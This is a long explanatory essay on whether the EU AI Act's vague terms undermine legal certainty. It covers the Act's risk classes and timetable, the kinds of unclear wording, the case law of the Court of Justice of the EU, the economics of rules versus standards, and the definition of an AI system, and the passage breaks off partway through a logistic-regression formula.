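# Does the EU AI Act leave too much room for interpretation? Vague terms, legal certainty and the case for concrete wording

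## What the AI Act does and where its wording is open

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation on the sale and use of artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Like every EU regulation, it directly binds companies and authorities in all member states. It sets duties for AI systems according to the harm they could do. There are almost no duties for a spam filter and many for a program that ranks job applicants. Some uses, such as social scoring, are illegal. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

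A good deal therefore depends on words such as "significant", "appropriate" and "acceptable", which the Act uses often and mostly leaves undefined. Critics object that companies cannot tell what the Act requires of them, and that the public cannot tell what protections it has. Defenders answer that fixed technical terms would be out of date within a few years. The EU's legislators have agreed with the critics on at least one term. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law in force since 27 July 2026 (the 2026 amendment), states that the Act's definition of a "safety component" did not give providers "the necessary clarity", and replaces that definition.

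### Risk classes and general-purpose models

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest level, unacceptable risk, covers nine practices that the Act bans. They include harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and real-time facial recognition by police in public places. Most of the bans have conditions or exceptions. The 2026 amendment added the ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

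High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety check by an independent body. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and border control. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm.

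Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image generators must mark the output as artificial. All other systems count as minimal risk, and the Act sets no specific duties for them, though providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy".

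Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral. A model is the trained component, and a system is what someone builds around it for users. The European Parliament's research service explains in its briefing *AI Act* that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of the training content, though the rules are somewhat lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model is still a high-risk system, so both sets of rules can apply to one product.

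### Roles, supervision and fines

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a software house sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers, the software house is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both definitions in full. Neither depends on where the company is based, and the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it.

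National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment (EUR-Lex) also gives the AI Office sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The first category has exceptions, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. OpenAI's own chatbot thus comes under the AI Office, while a start-up's tutoring program built on OpenAI's model comes under a national authority. Many bodies therefore apply the same words, and the legislators themselves mention a risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states.

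The Act sets three levels of fines. Breaching a ban can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the previous year, and breaching most other duties up to €15 million or 3%, as the law firm Orrick explains in *The EU AI Act* (2024). Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €140 million for a banned practice, and a small firm with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €700,000. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can separately fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase that fine.

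### What applies in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages. Article 113, as amended, sets these dates:

| Date | What applies from then on |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, governance, most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
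| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

Generative systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The bans, the transparency duties and the rules for models now apply. The duties for high-risk systems, which make up much of the Act, do not yet apply. They were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products, but the legislators postponed both dates, mainly because the technical standards were late.

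Even after those dates, a high-risk system that was already on the market is exempt from the new duties unless its provider makes "significant changes" to its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. No authority has yet enforced the high-risk duties, so providers have to prepare for them using the text and whatever guidance exists.

### Four kinds of unclear wording

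People who call the Act unclear may mean quite different things, and a cure for one kind of unclarity can be useless against another.

A term is vague if it has clear cases and clear non-cases but no sharp line between them. One example is the Act's definition of "real-time" facial recognition, which requires capture, comparison and identification to occur "without a significant delay". A match two seconds after a camera films someone is a clear case, and a search through last month's footage is a clear non-case, but a match after ten minutes is borderline. The definition includes "limited short delays" so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly, but it does not specify how long those delays can be. Real-time use is banned, with exceptions, while use after a significant delay is legal but classed as high-risk.

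Vague wording also makes it harder for a computer to check compliance. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) looks at which kinds of logic a formal version of the Act would need. It finds that some phrases, such as "strictly necessary" in the exceptions to the facial-recognition ban, seem to call for fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. The paper's list of fuzzy expressions also includes "at a minimum", from the article on technical documentation. That entry seems misplaced, because the phrase only means that the documentation must contain the items listed in Annex IV and may contain more.

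Ambiguity is a different problem, in which a text has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be precise. The 2026 amendment was meant to clarify what a safety component is, but it created a new ambiguity. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if its sole use is for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation" and a few other functions. If "non-safety related aspects" applies to the whole list, software that automates a safety task is not exempt, but if it applies only to "user assistance", all automation is exempt. Recital 7 of the amendment lists the same functions but attaches the phrase to quality control alone, which favours the wider exemption. The next paragraph of the article narrows the problem, because it makes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety a safety component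 regardless. It remains unclear whether the exemption covers systems that serve safety but whose failure would endanger nobody, such as a redundant check on a lift door.

Some ambiguities are harmless. The AI Office can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is about €274,000 a day if "average daily" applies to both income and turnover, and €100 million a day if it applies only to income. The same provision requires payments to be proportionate, so a court seems very unlikely to choose the larger figure.

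Elsewhere the Act imposes a duty but leaves out part of its content. This is missing specification, and it usually appears with the word "appropriate". Under Article 20, a provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", but the article does not specify which failures call for a recall and which for a software update. Article 36 also uses "as appropriate", but adds a criterion. An authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the status of a body that certifies AI systems "depending on the seriousness of the failure", which still requires judgement.

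The ninth ban shows how hard it is to close such gaps by adding words. It exempts a provider whose system was not meant to produce the forbidden images if the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Recital 12 gives examples, such as filters and training the model to refuse. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, so the explanation of "adequate" relies on another open term.

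Finally, some terms name contested values. Providers of high-risk systems must look for biases likely to "have a negative impact on fundamental rights". Suppose two groups of loan applicants repay at different rates. A bank can apply the same credit-score threshold to everyone or approve the same share of each group, but in general it cannot do both, and people disagree about which policy is fair. Neither better data nor a sharper definition of "bias" will settle that disagreement, unless the definition adopts one side's view. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested".

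A phrase can belong to several of these kinds. The Article 6(3) exemption depends on whether a system poses "a significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights" of persons, where "significant" is vague and "fundamental rights" refers to a contested value.

### Open texture

Careful drafting can reduce all of this, but only up to a point. In his 1945 essay "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this limit for ordinary empirical words and called it "open texture". We know well enough what gold is, but if someone found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, our present use of the word would not settle whether it was gold. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, because more exact rules can make a vague word more precise but cannot cover every unforeseen situation.

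The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the term to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example, from a 1958 article, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. An ordinary car falls in the core of the rule, where its meaning is settled. Roller skates, bicycles and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where the meaning of "vehicle" is unsettled and a judge has to decide. Hart argued that every general rule has a penumbra because legislators cannot foresee all the facts and have not fully settled their own aims for cases they did not foresee.

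Even the AI Act's definition of "provider" has open texture. It fits a firm that hires programmers to write a recruitment tool. But suppose a manager asks an AI coding agent for help with a pile of applications, and the agent, unprompted, writes and runs a program that ranks them. It is less clear whether the employer has developed an AI system and put it into service, or merely used one supplied by the agent's maker. Legislators sometimes add a catch-all for cases they cannot foresee. The 2026 amendment, for example, lists types of AI technology so that certification bodies can state what they are competent to test, and the last entry covers "emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes".

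### Documents that fill in the Act

Companies and courts do not have to work from the articles alone. Six kinds of text help to settle what an open term means:

- Recitals are the numbered reasons printed before the articles; they do not bind on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.
- Commission guidelines are the Commission's published reading of the Act, which does not bind courts.
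- Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request; a provider who follows one is presumed to comply once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal.
- Codes of practice are voluntary rulebooks, drawn up with the AI Office's support, that providers can use to demonstrate compliance, though without that presumption.
- Delegated acts are binding rules with which the Commission supplements the Act or changes non-essential parts of it, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.
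- Court rulings settle what the Act means in a dispute, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word.

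## Legal certainty and the choice between precise rules and flexible standards

Legislators can settle what a law requires when they write it, or leave part of that decision to the people who apply it. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a precise rule, because drivers know in advance which speeds are illegal. "Drive safely" is a flexible standard, because police and judges decide what it requires of a particular driver on a particular road. The AI Act contains both precise rules, such as a numerical computing threshold for general-purpose models, and flexible standards, such as duties to take "appropriate" measures. EU law requires a minimum of clarity from all legislation, but that minimum is fairly low. Above it, legislators can choose between rules and standards, and most of the dispute about the Act is over the choices they made.

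### What the Court of Justice requires

Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know their rights and duties and foresee how authorities will apply the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually requires rules to be "clear and precise", so that individuals can tell "unequivocally" what their rights and duties are. Few laws would pass if the Court applied this literally. In practice it is much more lenient, as it was in its 2017 ruling against the Russian oil company Rosneft.

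In 2014 the EU imposed sanctions on Russia's oil industry and required member states to back them with penalties, including criminal ones. According to the judgment, reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, Rosneft argued that four expressions in the sanctions regulation were too unclear to support such penalties: "financial assistance", "transferable securities", "shale" and "waters deeper than 150 metres". The company said that even geologists disagreed about what counts as shale, and that nobody could tell from what point to measure the 150 metres. The depth limit left room for dispute even though it was a precise rule with a number.

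Laws that impose penalties need to be especially clear. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishment for acts that were not an offence when the person committed them. Legislation must also define offences and penalties clearly, because the ban would achieve little if an authority could decide afterwards what a vague phrase had prohibited. The Court of Justice held in *Advocaten voor de Wereld* (2007), and repeated in *Rosneft*, that people must be able to know from the wording, if necessary with the help of the courts' interpretation, which acts will make them criminally liable.

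This test closely follows the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. That court is not an EU body, but the CJEU follows its reading of the European Convention on Human Rights where the Charter protects the same right. *Legislative Drafting and Human Rights* (Robinson, 2011) quotes two of its judgments at length. One of them, *Sunday Times* (1979), concerned a newspaper that British courts had stopped from publishing an article on the drug thalidomide. The judges required that citizens be able to foresee the consequences of their actions "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances". They added that absolute certainty is unattainable and that pursuing it can make the law too rigid.

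In *Cantoni* (1996), a French supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacies may sell, including vitamin C, argued that the legal definition of "medicinal product" was too vague. The French government replied that it could not list every such product because there were thousands and the number changed almost daily. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that general categories leave grey areas, and found this compatible with the Convention if the definition is "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases". It did not say how large that majority must be. How clear a law must be also depends on its subject and whom it addresses, and people may have to take legal advice to find out what it means.

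The CJEU applied all of this to Rosneft's four expressions and found them clear enough. It also held that courts may clarify criminal liability gradually, from case to case, as long as each interpretation is reasonably foreseeable. Member states could therefore introduce penalties before the Court had interpreted the regulation. Without gradual clarification, it would be hard to enforce any general law for the first time, because no court would yet have interpreted its open terms.

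Another part of the judgment suggests how much ambiguity the Court tolerates. The Court had to decide whether "financial assistance" covered a bank that merely processes a payment. Germany argued that it did not, while the United Kingdom, Estonia and the Commission argued that it did, citing the Commission's own guidance. France took a position in between. The Court sided with Germany. For more than two years, banks had worked under a term that governments and the Commission read in three different ways, and the Court still considered it clear enough to support criminal penalties.

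The AI Act's fines are administrative, but Article 49 may still apply to them. In *Dlhopolec*, a Slovak case, the CJEU (2026) considered how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the penalty is. Slovakia requires anyone who enters a company in its register of public-sector partners to be impartial towards that company. For a breach of this rule, it fined the company the whole economic benefit gained from its dealings with the state. The Court regarded this as a criminal penalty, subject to a final check by the Slovak court. The AI Act's fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover would probably count as criminal too, though the Court has not ruled on the Act.

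The CJEU accepted the open term "impartiality" in principle. The Slovak law mentioned personal and financial ties, and giving an authority some discretion does not by itself make a provision unclear. However, the Court objected to the fine because the authority imposed it automatically and could not adjust it to the seriousness of the breach. A penalty can therefore be predictable but still unlawful because it is too rigid.

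### How often EU acts fail the test

Nobody seems to have published a count of the EU acts that courts have struck down for vagueness. The best-known challenges failed. In *Advocaten voor de Wereld*, the Court upheld the European arrest warrant's list of offences, which includes categories as broad as "computer-related crime", because the law of the country issuing the warrant must define the offence. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that punishes pollution caused by "serious negligence", but the Court found the term compatible with legal certainty (CML CMI Database, whose summary says "gross negligence"). *ECJ Ruled on Reporting Obligations for Aggressive Tax Planning* (Wahl, 2024) describes a more recent challenge by Belgian tax advisers to a directive that obliges them to report certain cross-border "arrangements" to the authorities. They considered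 "arrangement", "intermediary" and "participant" too imprecise, but the Court disagreed. Because these are prominent cases rather than a sample, they do not show how often such challenges fail.

One challenge that did succeed was *Gebroeders van Es Douane Agenten BV v Inspecteur der Invoerrechten en Accijnzen* (1996), decided by the European Court of Justice. A customs agent had imported four consignments of maize residues from Argentina into the Netherlands, and the inspector charged a levy of almost 1.2 million guilders. He relied on a 1974 Commission regulation that set exact limits for starch, protein and oil. The EU had since replaced the tariff headings those limits belonged to, and the Commission had failed to update the regulation. The Court held that traders could no longer determine the regulation's scope, so the inspector could not apply it. Its wording was precise with hardly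 any vague terms, but its scope had become uncertain because it was out of date.

A challenge to the AI Act's open terms themselves would therefore very likely fail. "Significant risk of harm" is no vaguer than "serious negligence", and the Act's recitals and examples help to explain it. A company that contests a particular fine has a better chance, because the CJEU explained in *Dlhopolec* that when courts interpret a provision in an unforeseeable way, the interpretation must be rejected but the provision remains valid. The Court also uses flexible standards of its own, such as the rule that EU institutions owe damages only for a "sufficiently serious breach" of EU law. *Sufficiently Serious Breach in EU Law* (Pavelek and Marek, 2024) describes this test as useful for individual cases but hard to predict.

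The Act's wording could pass the Court's test and still be bad policy if companies have to spend a lot of money to understand it or if it protects the public badly.

### What precision costs and what it saves

The standard economic treatment of this choice is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A precise rule takes more work to write but less to apply, because legislators gather information, weigh the options and fix the result before anyone acts. With a flexible standard, much of that work comes later. Each company has to predict what an authority will decide, usually with a lawyer's help, and the authority then has to decide.

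Precise rules are therefore most useful for questions that come up often. When thousands of people face the same question, a rule saves each of them from working out the answer separately. Drivers choose a speed every day, for example, so it makes sense to set a speed limit. Answering a question in advance is wasteful if it comes up only once in ten years.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that it costs €2 million more to write a precise rule for some part of the AI Act than to write "appropriate", because the Commission has to commission tests and consult experts. Suppose also that the precise rule saves €5,000 per AI system in legal advice and official time. The rule then pays from 400 systems on, since 400 × €5,000 is €2 million. If technical change forces the Commission to rewrite the rule once at the same cost, it pays only from 800 systems on. In general, a precise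 rule pays if

*n* × *s* > *F* × (1 + *r*)

where *n* is the number of systems, *s* the saving per system, *F* the extra cost of writing and *r* the number of rewrites.

The formula still leaves out mistakes. A precise rule usually covers some cases it should not and misses others it should cover. A speed limit of 100 km/h restricts a good driver on an empty road, and it permits 95 km/h in fog. Suppose the rule wrongly covers 5% of the systems, and each of these spends €40,000 on needless compliance. That averages €2,000 across all systems and reduces the net saving to €3,000. If the rule also misses one harmful system in a thousand, and that system does €1 million of damage, the net saving falls by another €1,000.

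| Invented case | Net saving per system | Extra cost of writing | Rule pays from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mistakes, no rewrite | €5,000 | €2 million | 400 systems |
| No mistakes, one rewrite | €5,000 | €4 million | 800 systems |
| Covers 5% too many | €3,000 | €2 million | 667 systems |
| Also misses one harmful system in 1,000 | €2,000 | €2 million | 1,000 systems |
| Both mistakes and one rewrite | €2,000 | €4 million | 2,000 systems |

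If mistakes cost an average of €5,000 or more per system, the precise rule never saves money, however many systems there are. But authorities also make mistakes when they apply a flexible standard, and companies make mistakes when they try to predict the authorities' decisions, so the calculation should include only the difference between the two error rates. Kaplow also pointed out that a precise rule does not have to be crude. Legislators can add a lower limit for fog, but this makes the rule longer and more expensive.

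In this calculation, AI systems can be counted together only if they raise the same question under the Act. Four hundred programs that rank job applicants may well do so, but a mixture of exam graders, lie detectors and credit-scoring systems probably does not. The choice between a precise rule and a flexible standard therefore has to be made term by term, and a verdict on the whole Act is not very informative. EU institutions also bear the cost of drafting, while companies and national authorities bear most of the cost of interpretation. Legislators who look only at their own budget and timetable will therefore write fewer precise rules than would be worthwhile.

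The calculation also depends on more exact wording reducing disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for this. It draws on legal systems to study the written principles that developers use to train AI models. A panel of language models judged whether behaviour in 5,000 scenarios, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, complied with such principles. The judgments became significantly more consistent when the researchers revised ambiguous principles. However, short principles for chatbots are very different from an EU regulation, and judgments can be consistent but wrong.

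### The case against flexible wording

The most common complaint is that companies cannot foresee their liability. A provider that misjudges what "appropriate" requires may learn of its mistake only when it is fined. Open wording can also favour the firms that worry least about the law, because a cautious firm may pay for protection it does not need or keep a harmless product off the market, while a bolder competitor takes the risk and wins the customers.

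Under the case law, authorities may not punish on the basis of an interpretation that nobody could foresee, and they must take the circumstances of the breach into account. The judges in *Cantoni* also expected professionals to take special care in assessing their risks, and nearly all of the Act's duties fall on professionals. These safeguards help more in court than in planning, because a start-up that must decide this month whether to launch a product gains little from a judgment three years later.

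Uneven enforcement is a second worry. Two national authorities can interpret "significant" differently in good faith, so that one allows a system and the other orders its withdrawal. The CJEU can impose a single interpretation only once a case reaches it, and many companies will comply with a doubtful order because a lawsuit would cost more. Precise rules do not guarantee equal treatment either, since an authority with five inspectors will enforce the same speed limit differently from one with fifty. But a precise rule at least lets outsiders see which authority is failing to enforce it.

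Flexible wording may also favour large firms, because a legal opinion costs about the same whatever the size of the client. An opinion costing €30,000 takes 0.3% of annual turnover from a firm with €10 million and 0.0015% from one with €2 billion. The large firm can also afford to defend its interpretation in court, and if it wins, the ruling helps to settle what the law means. Detailed rules can have a similar problem, depending on who writes them. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024) note in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* that mainly industry-driven private organisations develop harmonised standards, and that small firms, trade unions and consumer groups have little insight into the process. Large firms can send staff to the committees for years. A small firm is better off with a precise rule only if the rule is short and others have not written it against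 the firm's interests.

Civil society groups often make the opposite complaint from businesses. They fear that the duties are so loose that companies will define them for themselves, making the Act ineffective. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in *Working Law* (2016). US anti-discrimination law did not specify what employers had to do, so employers created policies, training courses and complaint offices. Judges then came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, even where they did little for employees. An AI provider could similarly produce an impressive risk-management file without changing the system.

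Defenders can reply that vague duties can also work against providers. A provider that does only the minimum cannot be sure that an authority will accept it, whereas under a precise rule it knows exactly how much it must do. A requirement to do what is "appropriate" can also demand more from a hospital than any fixed number that legislators would have been willing to impose on everyone. But this depends on authorities having the staff and confidence to insist on a demanding interpretation. If they rarely inspect anyone, the company's own interpretation will usually stand.

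### The case for flexible wording

Technology changes faster than legislation, which scholars call the pacing problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the legislators were still negotiating over the Commission's proposal, and they had to add rules for a kind of model that the proposal had barely considered. Robinson points out that drafters who try to list every case in advance also produce an unreadable text, and gives the example of the Prussian code of 1794, which had more than 19,000 articles. Open wording can last much longer. Larsson and colleagues observe that Sweden still uses a contracts act from 1915, although the ways people make contracts have changed enormously.

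But technological change does not explain all of the AI Act's open terms. People disagree about what counts as a "significant" risk to a job applicant's rights regardless of whether a neural network or a clerk with a checklist screens the applications.

Legislators can also keep the law up to date by writing precise text and changing it when necessary. Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, within the eight areas legislators chose. Larsson and colleagues, who worked from a leaked draft of January 2024, count this as flexibility too and warn that it makes the law less predictable. A developer may know that its system is outside the list today but not whether it will still be next year. If the Commission adds the system later, the developer may find it hard or even impossible to comply, because nobody kept proper records when collecting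 and labelling the training data.

Frequent change is a different problem from vagueness. A list that changes every two years can be clear on any given day, while a word like "appropriate" may remain unclear for decades even if nobody amends it. A company with a short product cycle would probably find the changing list easier to work with, at least if it gets enough notice. The maize case shows that someone also has to make the updates.

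Precise rules also invite evasion. If a duty starts at a fixed number, companies can design their products to stay just below it. Tax law has long dealt with this problem. According to Wahl, the directive that the Belgian advisers challenged no longer tries to define aggressive tax planning. It uses indicators instead, and the resulting reports help authorities and legislators find and close loopholes. An AI company could likewise split one program into several that each fall outside a narrow definition. The usual response is to add a clause against circumvention to the precise rule. Most companies can then rely on the number, and only those that behave oddly near the limit have to worry about the clause. Companies can also evade vague rules. If a duty depends on whether a risk is "significant", a company may be able to avoid it without redesigning anything, by arguing that its risk is insignificant.

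Another argument for flexible standards is that when legislators wrote the Act, nobody had much experience with, say, human oversight of automated recruitment. A flexible standard lets authorities decide after they have seen how systems work and what goes wrong. In Kaplow's terms, it can cost less to gather information later, when there is more of it. This is a good reason to begin with open wording, but a weaker reason to keep it. Authorities have to publish what they learn, and someone has to turn it into guidance or a more precise rule. Otherwise each company has to work out for itself what the authorities already know. So far, there are no enforcement decisions on the high-risk duties to learn from.

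Finally, open wording makes political agreement possible. The AI Act needed the support of the European Parliament and of a qualified majority of member states, which disagreed about policing, innovation and fundamental rights. According to He et al., when legislation can be read in several ways, each side can expect its own reading to prevail and is more willing to vote for the text. Without vague wording, some clauses of the Act might not have been adopted.

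Critics can accept this and still object that the legislators agreed on wording and left others to settle the disagreement. Larsson and colleagues worry that decisions about the Act's scope and content are moving from elected politicians to the Commission and the standards bodies, though they concede that a law on such a fast-moving subject needs some flexibility. The objection is strongest where the open question is about values, because a standards committee may know more than a parliament about measuring error rates but has no better claim to decide which errors are fair.

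### Complying while the meaning is open

Companies have to act before these arguments are settled. *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law* (Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues, 2025) uses the AI Act to discuss how organisations deal with this. It starts from the premise that a company has to interpret a duty before it can design a way to comply. At some point the company needs "closure", which roughly means settling on an interpretation and working with it, even though the law itself remains open.

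Open wording does not make compliance impossible, and companies can start work before every term has a definition. A provider of recruitment software, for example, must make human oversight possible. Its programmers cannot implement "oversight" until someone decides what it means in the product, such as letting recruiters see the reasons for each ranking and overrule it. The company can record why it chose this interpretation, build the screens, and revise them if the Commission or a court interprets the requirement differently. European firms have worked in much this way since 2018 under the EU's data protection regulation, which requires "appropriate" security measures.

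A flexible standard makes compliance more expensive, because each company has to work out for itself what the standard requires, and two careful companies can reach different answers. Those answers are also hard to change once they are built into software, training data and contracts with customers. And if most of an industry settles on the same convenient interpretation before any authority has given its own, the first authority to demand more will have to explain why so many professionals got it wrong.

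## The definition of an AI system

Most of the AI Act, including its bans, high-risk duties and transparency rules, applies only to "AI systems", however much harm other programs could do. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

### Seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little:

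| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | "machine-based system" | A clerk with a paper checklist |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Tools under full manual control |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because of "may" |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing, because either kind is enough |
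| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Programs that only follow hand-written rules |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Very little, because the list is open |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Very little, because the possibility is enough |

Villalobos-Quesada (2026), in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, notes that tax calculators and rule-based spell checkers also run on machines, have objectives and produce outputs that influence something. Yet under Recital 12, the definition should not cover "simpler traditional software".

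Under Recital 12, autonomy requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission considers this met when a person types in data and the system produces an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) show that autonomy can mean either running without help, which ordinary software also does, or producing output that does not follow from rules written by people, which is almost the same as inference.

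The remaining term, "infers", usually refers in machine learning to running a finished model on new data. The Act, however, requires a system to infer *how* to generate its outputs, and the Commission takes this to refer to the building of the system. A programmer writes the rules that a tax calculator uses to get from income to tax, whereas a spam filter's training process derives the words to look for from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam.

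Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) draw much the same line in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*. A compiler, which translates program code into machine instructions, is not AI, however complex it is. A system that decides asylum applications is AI if it learned how to decide them from data, but a system that did the same job using only rules written by officials would fall outside the Act.

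The Act does not specify how much of the method must come from data. This hardly matters for a large language model, whose developers set billions of parameters through training. Hermanns and colleagues expect that many programmers will never face the question, because most of the systems they build clearly learn from data. The difficult cases are older and simpler methods, some of which banks and hospitals still use.

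### Why the legislators dropped the list of techniques

The Commission's 2021 proposal instead defined an AI system as software that was built with a technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs for objectives set by humans. The annex had three groups of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (including expert systems), and statistical approaches together with search and optimisation methods.

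According to Poretschkin and Naeven, critics objected mainly that the proposed definition would cover many conventional programs. For example, a school's program for calculating average grades arguably uses a "statistical approach". Others feared that the definition's list of techniques would miss future ones. The proposal allowed the Commission to update the list by delegated act, but some scholars doubted that it could keep up.

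In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the annex. The Council's draft required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. One of the two recitals explaining these approaches named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as machine learning. The Parliament's June 2023 version, reproduced in *The open texture of 'algorithm' in legal language* (Baldini and De Benedetto, 2024), mentioned neither techniques nor inference, so a tax calculator could have met the definition.

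The final text follows the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* (Egleston and Twiggs, 2024) traces the Act's wording to a 2019 OECD recommendation. But the OECD added implicit objectives, inferred outputs and adaptiveness only when it revised that definition in 2023, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains.

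The new definition needs no updating, resembles the one other countries use, and removes averages and other simple statistics from the Act's scope. However, developers can no longer look up their method in a list. Recital 12 still mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but it does not name logistic regression.

### The Commission's guidelines

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that Commission departments disagreed over whether the Act should cover logistic regression, which banks widely use for credit scoring, and that this delayed the Commission's guidelines on the definition. The Commission published them on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July.

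The guidelines place all the main kinds of machine learning inside the definition, with examples such as spam filters, fraud detection and robot arms that learn by trial and error. They also include systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts. Four groups may fall outside:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up a physical weather simulation.
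- Basic data processing, such as databases, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules.
- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The Commission explains that such systems can infer only narrowly, because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". It does not define "limited", and the phrase does not describe its own examples well. A neural network that approximates the behaviour of clouds in a weather simulation may be very good at analysing patterns. The ability to adjust after deployment cannot be decisive either, since the Act makes adaptiveness optional. Excluding the chess program is also odd, because the guidelines elsewhere list "search and optimisation methods" among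 the techniques that make a system AI.

The Commission also offers two rough indicators. Long-established use suggests that a system does only "basic data processing", and a system falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could match its performance. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calls the first indicator "bizarre" in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), and the second is no better. Taken literally, it would exempt a neural network for hiring that predicts job performance no more accurately than an average does, so a provider could avoid the Act because its product works badly. The Commission kept both passages when it adopted the guidelines in July.

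### A spreadsheet, a credit score and an expert system

A spreadsheet formula that rejects every loan applicant earning less than €2,000 a month is the easiest case to classify. Its decisions can do real harm, but it is not an AI system under the Act or the guidelines because a person wrote the whole rule. The 2021 definition would probably have excluded it too. However, spreadsheets can also fit a line to past data and extend it, and then the data determine part of the formula.

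Logistic regression works in a similar way. In credit scoring, it estimates the probability *p* that a borrower will repay:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

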